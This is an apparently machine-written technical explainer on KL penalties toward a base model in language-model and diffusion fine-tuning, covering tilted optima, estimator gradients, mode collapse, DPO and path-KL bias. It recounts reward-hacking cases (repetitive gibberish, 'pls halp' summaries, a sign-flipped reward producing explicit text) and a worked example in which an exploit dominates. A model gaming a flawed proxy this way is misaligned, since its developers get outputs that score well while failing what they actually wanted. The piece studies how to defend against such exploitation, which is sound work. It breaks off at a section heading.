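# KL regularisation toward the base model as a defence against reward exploitation, and when it provably works

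## The KL penalty and the distribution it aims at

KL regularisation is a way to fine-tune a generative model toward a goal while keeping it close to the original model. Developers use it mainly when they train against a measure of quality that they do not fully trust. The training objective combines a reward for outputs that score well with a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have shifted from the original model's. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular regulariser, present in most implementations as of 2026. The penalty was first used with sequence and language models, and developers of image-generating diffusion models have since adopted it.

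Reward fine-tuning starts from a base model, written p0, which has learned from many examples to produce plausible outputs. For a given prompt, p0 assigns every possible output x a probability p0(x). During training, the model repeatedly generates outputs, a program scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The result is the fine-tuned model, p.

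The score used in training is rarely the true reward u, which is what the designers want to maximise. Measuring u may require an expert, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a clinical note and a lawyer checking a brief. Nobody can commission such a review for every output used in training, so training maximises a proxy reward r instead. The proxy may be a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which of several outputs a person would prefer, or another language model acting as a judge. Wherever r and u disagree, training can raise r in ways that lower u or leave it unchanged. This is called reward exploitation, reward hacking or overoptimisation.

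*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports an early and rather extreme case of reward exploitation. The team trained a language model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, as scored by a classifier trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Without a KL penalty, the model gave nearly the same continuation to every passage, a string of words that included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, produced somewhat more varied gibberish with the same score, because nothing in the objective favoured natural language.

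### The objective

The KL divergence of p from p0 is

KL(p‖p0) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / p0(x)]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model. The divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over outputs drawn from p, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the fine-tuned model always gives one particular output that the base model gave one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Training code can estimate the divergence with little compute by sampling an output from p, computing its log-probability under both models, and subtracting the base model's value from the fine-tuned model's.

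Swapping the two models changes the answer. KL(p‖p0) is large when the fine-tuned model makes common what the base model made rare. KL(p0‖p) is large when the fine-tuned model stops producing things that the base model used to produce. The usual penalty takes the form KL(p‖p0), which gives the objective

J(p) = E_p[r] − β KL(p‖p0)

where E_p[r] is the average proxy reward of outputs from p. The penalty strength β sets the price of divergence: each nat costs β units of reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the base.

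Ziegler and colleagues implemented this by subtracting β log [p(x)/p0(x)] from the score of each output. The term keeps outputs varied. In their style tasks it was also part of the task itself, since the labellers judged only tone and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent. Most importantly for exploitation, the term stops the model from moving too far from the range where r is valid. A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs of the base model or models close to it, so there is little reason to trust its scores elsewhere. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the KL penalty as the most common way to keep a reward model accurate, but notes that the penalty also limits how much the model being trained can learn.

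Some developers prefer to fix a KL budget and maximise reward within it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is equivalent to using a KL penalty, because the budgeted problem is convex and β is its Lagrange multiplier. Sweeping β from large to small therefore gives the highest proxy reward available at every budget. Ziegler's team used a fixed budget in some experiments, adjusting β during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for one style task and 10 for another.

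### Where the penalty came from

The idea came to neural sequence models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and fine-tuned the network on rules of melody from a composition textbook. They knew the rules were incomplete, so they relied on the frozen copy for everything the rules left out. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, they found that the model could exploit the reward by writing a lone "N" over and over or an endless chain of carbon atoms, so they patched the reward by hand.

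Ziegler's team extended the penalty to large pre-trained language models and to rewards learned from human comparisons. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same method to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They also trained models at different values of β. Human labellers judged the summaries better after light optimisation. Heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference and the summaries were full of misspelt pleas such as "pls halp". These runs all included the penalty, so including it was evidently not enough to prevent reward exploitation.

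### The tilted distribution

The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines of algebra. Both terms of J are averages over p, so they fit under one average:

J(p) = E_p[ r(x) − β log (p(x)/p0(x)) ] = −β E_p[ log p(x) − log (p0(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The product p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, which is also the base model's average of exp(r/β). Dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution:

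p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Replacing p0 exp(r/β) by Z p* in the line above, and taking log Z out of the average because it is a constant, leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p and p* are the same distribution. Maximising reward minus a penalty for leaving p0 is therefore equivalent to minimising KL(p‖p*), and any model p falls short of the maximum of J by exactly β KL(p‖p*).

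Ziegler's paper already contains the formula for p*. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces it to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. The paper also describes how p* approaches the base model as β grows and, as β shrinks toward zero, concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward among those the base model can produce.

Nobody can simply compute p* and sample from it, since Z is a sum over every possible text. The ratio between two outputs is simple, though, because Z cancels. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes it as

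p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = [p0(x₁)/p0(x₂)] × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

If the proxy ranks a bad output above a good one, the tilt shifts the odds toward the bad one by a factor exponential in the difference between their proxy scores. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler's team normalised their reward model to have variance one on the base model's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that setting, scoring one standard deviation higher than another output multiplies an output's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For Reddit posts they used β = 0.03, which makes the factor about 300 trillion. The target distribution can therefore be very far from the base model even when the penalty looks modest.

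### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, noticed that p* has the form of a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, which describes how plausible outputs are before the reward is considered, and the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence. Suppose that r(x) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and that β = 1. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and Bayes' rule makes p* the base model conditioned on being inoffensive. Its style and subject matter stay the same except where they affect whether a text is offensive. Fine-tuning under the penalty becomes variational inference, the standard way to fit a manageable distribution to a posterior that can't be computed directly, and J/β is the evidence lower bound.

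Treating the target distribution as a posterior explains why the penalty is needed even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the top-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and insist that it is a separate problem from a faulty reward. For example, a chatbot that gives the same sentence every time is a poor chatbot, even if that sentence is the best one. The posterior avoids collapse because its formula includes the prior.

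The Bayesian reading gives much less reassurance about exploitation, because Bayes' rule does not correct for errors in the evidence. Halving β squares the evidence factor exp(r/β), which amounts to counting the same evidence twice as if the two copies were independent. If r is wrong about some output, the error is counted twice as well. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy and that models trained against it can exploit its mistakes. They also say that their framework so far gives limited guidance on settings.

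### Three outputs

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible outputs. The base model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.899, a good answer with probability 0.100, and an exploit, which is strange text that the reward model scores too highly, with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5, so the proxy is wrong only about the exploit. The formula for p* then gives the following.

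| Model | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0 |
| p* at β = 3 | 86.1% | 13.4% | 0.5% | 0.159 | 0.108 | 0.01 |
| p* at β = 1 | 68.1% | 20.6% | 11.2% | 0.769 | −0.36 | 0.49 |
| p* at β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.69 | −4.6 | 6.2 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward rises slightly to a peak of about 0.108 near β = 3. It drops below the base model's value once β is a little under 2, and then falls sharply. In this example the penalty protects against the exploit, but only at strengths where fine-tuning achieves almost nothing.

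Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an identity that explains the turn. The change in true reward between p0 and p* equals the covariance, across the base model's outputs, of u with the density ratio p*/p0. When β is large, that ratio is nearly linear in r, so the change depends on the ordinary correlation between proxy and true reward on the base model's samples. This correlation is about 0.57 in the example, so a gentle tilt toward high proxy reward raises the true reward. As β falls, exp(r/β) shifts more weight to the outputs with the highest proxy scores, and eventually the exploit alone determines the result.

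A developer who checked the proxy against human ratings would probably miss the problem, since the two agree on 999 samples in a thousand. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which the base model produces bad outputs with total probability ε and the judge wrongly scores them γ higher than the good one. The judge's average error on the base model's samples shrinks in proportion to ε, so it looks well calibrated. Yet the bad outputs have half the probability under p* once β falls to γ / log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.001 and γ = 5, this threshold is 0.72. Making the bad outputs ten times rarer lowers it only to 0.54, because the threshold is proportional to γ but depends on ε only through a logarithm.

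*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for both directions of the penalty, and only KL(p‖p0) yields the exponential tilt. With KL(p0‖p), the optimum is β p0(x)/(λ − r(x)), where λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. This penalty discourages the model from abandoning its old outputs but does little to stop it from adopting a new one. In the three-output example at β = 1, the resulting model would produce the exploit about 80% of the time, compared with 11% for p*.

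### Reaching the target, and whether the target is safe

The table describes the theoretical optimum, p*. A real training run may end at a different distribution, which can be better or worse depending on the case. At β = 0.5, for example, p* has a very poor true reward. But a training algorithm learns only from outputs that it samples, and the base model produces the exploit once in a thousand tries. Suppose the run never samples the exploit and its probability stays negligible. The model then settles on the tilted distribution over the two remaining outputs, about 55% ordinary and 45% good, for a true reward of 0.45. This is higher than the true reward in any row of the table, even though J is only 0.25, compared with 1.58 at the optimum.

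The opposite can happen at β = 3, where p* is harmless. The model may end up with a distribution like the one in the β = 1 row, and do worse than the base model, if the algorithm overshoots or if its penalty has a different optimum from the one the developer intended. The obvious penalty for diffusion models has this second problem.

Any use of the penalty raises two questions, whether training reaches p* and whether p* is safe from the errors in r. Korbak and colleagues likewise distinguish failing to approximate the target from misspecifying it. Whether training reaches p* depends on the algorithm, the number of samples and the model's architecture. Whether p* is safe depends only on p0, r, u and β, so even a perfect optimiser would not change the answer.

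In one training run by Ziegler and colleagues, the optimisation worked but the target was wrong. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the pull toward natural language stayed in force. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty had kept the text fluent, which is all that closeness to that base model could ensure. A proof that an algorithm converges to p* would not have helped, because p* itself was the wrong target. Equally, a bound on the harm at p* doesn't help a developer whose training run ends elsewhere.

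## Whether language-model training reaches the tilted distribution

Training changes the parameters in many small steps meant to raise J, each estimated from texts the current model generates. The steps are directed toward p* only if these estimates are correct on average. In several widely used training programs, they are not, because of how the programs compute the KL penalty.

### Computing the penalty from samples

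A language model writes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log of the density ratio is a sum:

log [p(x) / p0(x)] = Σₜ log [p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / p0(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)]

The sum can be negative for a single text, although its average over texts from p, the KL divergence, cannot.

Developers use this number in one of two ways. Ziegler's team subtracted it from the reward, so it became part of the score that the optimiser maximised. Others put it in the loss, the function that the software differentiates to update the parameters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) attributes the popularity of the second option to GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

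The two placements have different effects. Let k be any quantity whose average over samples from p equals the divergence, and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Then

∇KL(p‖p0) = E_p[∇k] + E_p[k ∇log p]

Changing the parameters changes the value of k on each text (the first term) and how often each text is sampled (the second). Putting k in the loss gives only the first term, because the software cannot differentiate through sampling, while putting it in the reward gives only the second.

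Developers also choose between a fixed β and one that a controller adjusts to hold a KL budget. A fixed β fixes the target, whereas a controller moves the target during the run, toward the p* whose divergence matches the budget. For rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target pass rate instead. If the base model passes with probability a, then p* passes with probability μ when

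1/β = log [μ/(1 − μ)] + log [(1 − a)/a]

A target pass rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. The same β therefore sets quite different target pass rates for weak and strong base models.

### Three estimators and their gradients

Training programs mostly use three formulas for k, known as k1, k2 and k3, which John Schulman set out in a blog post. In the table, w stands for p0(x)/p(x), the inverse of the density ratio.

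| Estimator | Formula | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | zero | ∇KL(p‖p0) |
| k2 | ½ (log w)² | ∇KL(p‖p0) | neither divergence's gradient |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | ∇KL(p0‖p) | ∇KL(p‖p0) − ∇KL(p0‖p) |

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio, which is unbiased but noisy. k2 is less noisy on small samples but slightly biased. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. The added term averages zero, which keeps k3 unbiased, and usually cancels much of the noise. k3 is also never negative, and it is a good way to measure the divergence.

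A good measurement can still have the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed for estimators placed in the loss. Suppose the texts are fresh samples from p. The gradient of k1 is ∇log p, and its average is Σ p ∇log p = ∇Σ p = 0, because probabilities always sum to one. A developer who puts k1 in the loss has added noise and no penalty. The gradient of k2 is log(p/p0) ∇log p, which averages exactly ∇KL(p‖p0), so the one estimator that mismeasures the divergence has the intended gradient. For k3, the −log w part again averages zero, and the w part gives

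−Σ p (p0/p) ∇log p = −Σ p0 ∇log p = ∇KL(p0‖p)

This is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(p0‖p). (Most papers call KL(p‖p0) the reverse KL and KL(p0‖p) the forward KL, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the second.) Tang and Munos describe the regularising effect as incidental. Multiplying w − 1 by any constant c still gives a correct estimate of KL(p‖p0) on average, but the gradient becomes c ∇KL(p0‖p), which is zero when c = 0.

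GRPO puts the k3 estimator of the KL divergence in its loss. Dymetman describes GRPO as optimising precisely the KL-penalised objective. This is true of the objective as it is usually written, but the gradient the code computes is not the gradient of that objective.

### The optimum under the opposite divergence

Training with k3 in the loss therefore aims at the optimum for KL(p0‖p), which is not an exponential tilt. To derive its formula, note that the only part of KL(p0‖p) that depends on p is −Σ p0 log p. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero:

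r(x) + β p0(x)/p(x) − λ = 0, so p(x) = β p0(x) / (λ − r(x))

As λ rises from the highest reward, the total probability falls from infinity toward zero, so exactly one value of λ makes it equal 1.

Under the opposite penalty, the optimum's density ratio is β/(λ − r), whereas the tilted distribution's is exp(r/β)/Z. When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, both are close to 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the base model's average reward, so the choice of penalty makes little difference. When β is smaller, λ is just above the highest reward, and the density ratio of the top-scoring output becomes very large. In the three-output example at β = 3, the optimum under the opposite penalty produces the exploit 39% of the time, compared with 0.5% for p*, and has a true reward of about −1.9. Reducing the exploit's probability to 0.5% would require a β of about 6.

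### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos tested the gradients on a problem with 100 possible outputs, small enough to compute p* exactly. With the correct gradient, the model moved toward p* but stopped short of it, and the remaining distance shrank as they used more samples per step. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the model ended no closer to p* than it started. The k3 runs converged to β p0/(λ − r), as the derivation predicts.

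The difference was much harder to see when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient led to about the same reward at each level of divergence. They suggest that the model had stayed close enough to p0 for the two divergences to be nearly equal. To test models that started far apart, they then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

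The imitation experiment also exposed an error in token-level penalties. An unusual first word can lead to text where the two models differ more, and the full gradient attributes that later difference to the first word. It multiplies ∇log p(xₜ) by the sum of the log-ratios from token t to the end of the text, whereas a token-level loss keeps only the log-ratio at t. Including the later terms reduced the divergence faster. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds these terms to GRPO and estimates them with k1. A sum of k3 values is never negative, so it can only penalise a token, even one that leads back toward the base model.

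Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both placements, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics at four values of β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, some runs behaved as if they had no penalty, which the zero gradient implies, and others became unstable. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. This is probably because, by the formula in the table, that setting pulls p toward p0 in one divergence but pushes it away in the other, which rewards the model for abandoning outputs that the base model produces.

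The other two settings trained stably, and k1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, produced more accurate models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was about 16% on mathematics and 4% outside the training domain. The team could not explain the gap by the models' entropy or their divergence from p0. They also studied asynchronous training, where the texts come from an older copy of the model. None of the four settings has the correct gradient there, but the two stable ones still stabilised runs that failed without a penalty.

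### What convergence requires

J is strictly concave in the distribution p, so its only local maximum is the global maximum, p*. A run with exact gradients, small enough steps and a model able to represent p* should therefore converge to p*. Language-model training uses approximate gradients, and there is no guarantee that the model can represent p*.

Sampling error is worst for rare outputs. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each output x, the gradient of J for that score would be

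p(x) [r(x) − β log(p(x)/p0(x)) − J]

The probability of an output that starts at 0.001 therefore changes slowly, however high its reward. A batch of 16 sampled texts has a 98% chance of missing that output, in which case the update contains no information about its reward and can change its probability only indirectly. This can keep a model from learning an exploit, as in the example where the exploit was never sampled, but it can also keep the model from learning a rare correct solution.

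Training also slows down when the reward has low variance over the initial model's outputs. Razin and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the objective is then nearly flat around the initial model, and both the proxy and the true reward rise slowly. A reward model that ranks outputs more accurately does not necessarily have higher variance, so it can train the model more slowly than a less accurate one. Since the variance depends on which outputs the initial model produces, the same reward model may work quickly on one base model and very slowly on another. A run that stalls for this reason may look well regularised when it has only made little progress.

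Dymetman built an example in which the model cannot represent the target. The texts are three tokens long, each token takes one of three values, and a text is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before, so the first token can affect the third only through the second. As β falls, p* approaches the base model restricted to correct texts, which spreads its probability over all nine of them. The trained model put 97% of its probability on three texts at β = 0.2, and 97% on a single text at β = 0.1. Better approximations to p* were available within the same class of models, but a small β makes any gain in correctness outweigh the loss of variety, and the easiest way for such a model to be correct is to repeat one correct text.

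He then used exact gradients and a model that could represent the target. For small β, the model still collapsed. The early steps raised correctness so steeply that the model put nearly all its probability on one text before it got near p*. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the problem considerably, so the outcome depended on the path training took as well as on the objective.

Training for longer does not help when the target distribution is poor. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only for writing texts that the base model finds likely. The model solved 63.5% of a set of mathematics problems when they stopped training early, but 19.6% at the end of the run. The most likely texts tend to be short, and the model eventually learned to produce them.

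### Collapse onto a few outputs

Models trained with reinforcement learning often give a narrower range of answers than their base models, and there are at least three explanations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes it to the direction of the penalty, because in its experiments KL(p‖p0) left a single style of solution while KL(p0‖p) kept several. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the target p* is usually so concentrated that even a run that reached it exactly would collapse.

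Their argument follows from the odds between two outputs under p*. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's odds over the other by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. If two correct answers earn the same reward, this factor is 1, and the odds between them are the same as under the base model, whatever β is. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

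*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that p* gives some probability to every output that p0 can produce. Both this and the seemingly opposite result are correct, because that probability may be 10⁻⁴³, too low for anyone ever to see the output.

In simulations with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues found that training reached the predicted target. They calculated that the preferred output should switch from a common one with reward 0.75 to a rarer one with reward 1 as β fell below about 0.132, and the trained model switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Their language-model experiment is less clear evidence for the claim in the paper's title. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarded either answer equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1,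 which the base model favoured. But because the rewards were equal, p* keeps the base model's odds between the two answers at any β. Runs that settled on different answers cannot all have reached p*, so the training process caused at least part of this collapse.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes such a process. In its simplified model of training without a KL penalty, the correct solution that is most likely at the start eventually gets all the probability, even though all correct solutions earn the same reward. A KL penalty does little to prevent this if it is too weak, or if it has no gradient because the k1 estimator is used in the loss.

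GX-Chen's team proposed changing the target by adjusting the rewards. Every output that scores above a threshold gets the reward that makes it as likely under p* as a chosen common, high-scoring output. Most runs on the integer task then kept both answers. But the method relies heavily on the reward being right, because it also promotes rare exploits that score above the threshold. In the three-output example at β = 3, with the good answer as the chosen output, it would raise the exploit's share from 0.5% to about 12%. Weakening the penalty instead often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking, according to *SAGE* (2026). *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains toward the base model restricted to correct answers, using a family of divergences that balances precision against variety.

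### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for p* to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x) = β log [p*(x)/p0(x)] + β log Z

DPO assumes that a person prefers output x₁ to output x₂ with probability σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between two rewards matters, so the unknown log Z cancels. Putting the trainable model p in place of p* gives a loss for each comparison between a preferred output x₊ and a rejected one x₋:

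−log σ( β log [p(x₊)/p0(x₊)] − β log [p(x₋)/p0(x₋)] )

The developer minimises this over a fixed set of comparisons, as in ordinary supervised learning, without using a separate reward model or sampling from p. The minimum is at p* if there are unlimited comparisons covering every output and people choose as the formula assumes.

With finite data, the loss doesn't determine the probability of outputs that are missing from the comparisons. Suppose the data for the three-output example compare only the good answer with the ordinary one. At β = 1 the loss then fixes the odds between those two but not the probability of the exploit. A model that produces the exploit 99% of the time can fit the data exactly as well as p*, although its divergence from the base model is 6.8 nats and that of p* is 0.49. No term in the loss measures the divergence of the model's own outputs, so β is not the strength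 of a penalty on that divergence. If each pair appears only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so β doesn't limit even the outputs in the data.

Measuring KL(p‖p0) requires fresh text sampled from p. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses unlabelled text from the current model to add this measurement to a method that learns from fixed comparisons. It also notes that bounding the divergence does not bound the density ratio of a particular output, which affects how much data such methods need.

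### Measuring the distance to p*

Accuracy and divergence from the base model, which the language-model experiments report, do not show how far p is from p*. Rearranging the earlier identity for J gives that distance:

KL(p‖p*) = log Z − J(p)/β

Estimating J takes only samples from p, with their rewards and log-ratios. The difficult part is log Z.

For right-or-wrong rewards, log Z can be computed from the base model's pass rate a, using Dymetman's formula Z = 1 − a + a e^(1/β). Suppose a is 10% and β is set so that p* passes 90% of the time. Then log Z is about 2.2. A trained model that always gives the same correct answer, one the base model gave 1% of the time, has a perfect reward of 1. But its J/β is about −0.2, so it is 2.4 nats from p*. It would look better than p* on reward alone, because p* passes only 90% of the time.

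For other rewards, the simplest way to estimate Z is to average exp(r/β) over samples from the base model, but a few rare, high-scoring texts can dominate that average. Sequential Monte Carlo concentrates computation on those texts. It generates many texts in parallel and pauses every few tokens to weight each partial text by an estimate of how much probability p* gives to its continuations, relative to the distribution that generated it. It then drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights. The product of the average weights from each pause is an unbiased estimate of Z. Most rewards apply only to finished texts, so the method works well only with a good prediction of the final reward from a partial text.

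An estimate of Z that is right on average gives an estimate of log Z that is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave. The estimated distance between the model and p* is therefore also too low on average. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, log Z is 3.16, nearly all of it due to the exploit. A hundred samples from the base model have a 90% chance of missing the exploit, in which case the estimate of log Z is about 0.49. J/β has the same value for the training run that never found the exploit, so the measured distance for that run would be about zero, although the true distance is 2.7 nats.

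## Why the obvious penalty misleads diffusion and flow models

Training code can compute the KL penalty for a language model because the model assigns an explicit probability to every finished text. Diffusion and flow-matching models, the main kinds of image generator, provide no such probability for a finished image. Developers therefore penalise how far fine-tuning has changed the sampling process, which they can compute. The optimum under that penalty is usually not the tilted distribution.

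### From starting noise to final sample

Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into a sample through many small steps. The starting noise X0 is an array of independent standard normal numbers. A neural network adjusts the array at each step as time t runs from 0 to 1, and the array at t = 1 is the final sample X1. The sequence of arrays in between is the path. A text-to-image network also reads a prompt, which stays the same throughout.

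In the simplest version of flow matching, training mixes a real image X1 with independent noise X0 to give X_t = (1 − t)X0 + tX1. The network sees only the mixture and predicts the velocity X1 − X0. Many pairs could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction is their average, v(x, t). Diffusion models usually predict the noise in the mixture instead. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, put both kinds of model in a common form, in which each sampling step of length h is

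X_{t+h} = X_t + h [v(X_t, t) + ½σ(t)² s(X_t, t)] + σ(t) √h ε

Here ε is fresh normal noise and s is the score, the direction in which the log-density of arrays at time t rises fastest. We can compute s from the network's prediction, so it needs no separate training.

The developer chooses the noise level σ(t). Added noise spreads the arrays out, and the score term compensates exactly by pulling them back toward likely values. A perfectly trained base model therefore produces the same distribution of final samples at any noise level. However, σ changes how much the final image X1 depends on the starting noise X0. At σ = 0, the usual setting for flow matching and for the popular DDIM sampler for diffusion models, X0 determines the whole image. If the sampler adds a lot of noise early on, the image depends little on X0.

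### Penalising the path

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion with reinforcement learning, treating each sampling step as an action. They wanted to penalise the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' distributions of final images. But the probability of a final image is an integral over every starting noise and every path that could have led to it, which has no known closed form. Language models don't have this problem because the finished text contains every token chosen along the way, and so records the whole path.

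The individual steps are easy to compare. With σ above zero, each step draws the next array from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the network and whose variance is fixed. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Fan's team added these terms up over all the steps. For a flow model with very small steps, the sum becomes

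path KL = E_p ∫ w(t) ‖v(X_t, t) − v0(X_t, t)‖² dt, where w(t) = [1 + σ²t / (2(1 − t))]² / (2σ²)

and v0 is the base model's velocity. For a diffusion model, the squared difference is between noise predictions, with a different weight. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, describe the path KL as the standard replacement for the KL divergence between final samples, because the densities of final samples are too unreliable to use.

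The path KL is an upper bound on the quantity that Fan's team wanted. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives the bound from a general rule: discarding information, here everything except the final sample, can't increase a KL divergence. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, write out the difference:

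path KL = KL(p(X1) ‖ p0(X1)) + E_p[ KL(p(path | X1) ‖ p0(path | X1)) ]

The second term measures how differently the two models arrive at the same image. It is never negative, so a small path KL guarantees that the final samples are close to the base model's. But the term is also part of the objective, so the path penalty has a different optimum from the intended penalty.

DPOK follows even the path objective only approximately. Its gradient omits the effect of each step on which arrays the later steps visit, which saves computation. Token-level penalties in language-model training omit the same effect.

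### The value function bias

The sampler draws X0 from the same normal distribution before and after fine-tuning. Training can change only what happens next, so the objective is

E_p[r(X1)] − β E[ KL(p(path | X0) ‖ p0(path | X0)) ]

This is a separate problem for each starting noise, and each has the same form as the original KL-penalised objective. The solution is therefore a tilt within each starting noise:

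p(path | X0) = p0(path | X0) exp(r(X1)/β) / Z(X0)

The normaliser Z(X0) is the base model's average of exp(r(X1)/β) over the images it produces from that noise. Control theorists work with V(X0) = −β log Z(X0), the value function, which is the lowest expected cost achievable from X0 when cost means penalty minus reward. A promising starting noise, one that tends to lead to high-reward images, has a low V. Multiplying by the unchanged distribution of X0 gives

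p(X0, X1) = p0(X0, X1) exp([r(X1) + V(X0)]/β)

With β = 1 this is the formula that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derive. Averaging over the starting noise then gives the distribution of final samples:

p(x1) = p0(x1) exp(r(x1)/β) × E_p0[ exp(V(X0)/β) | X1 = x1 ]

This would be the tilted distribution without the last factor, the value function bias, which makes an image less likely if it tends to come from promising starting noises.

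The starting noise acts like a second prompt. Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty improves its answers to each prompt separately, which is appropriate because the user chooses the prompt. Fine-tuning with a path penalty likewise improves the images from each starting noise separately. But it doesn't matter which starting noise an image came from, and the correct tilt partly involves drawing noises that tend to lead to high-reward images more often. Fine-tuning can't do that if the starting noise X0 keeps its original distribution.

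In the extreme case of noiseless sampling, each X0 leads to a single image, so Z(X0) is exp(r(X1)/β) and V(X0) is −r(X1). The exponent r(X1) + V(X0) is then zero for every image, and the penalised optimum is the base model itself for any reward and any β. The same result follows from the weight w(t), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero, making the penalty on any change in velocity infinite. A developer can still sample without noise and penalise the squared velocity difference with a finite weight. Training can then change the images, but the penalty is no longer a KL divergence, and the theory does not imply that its optimum is p*.

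### A Gaussian example

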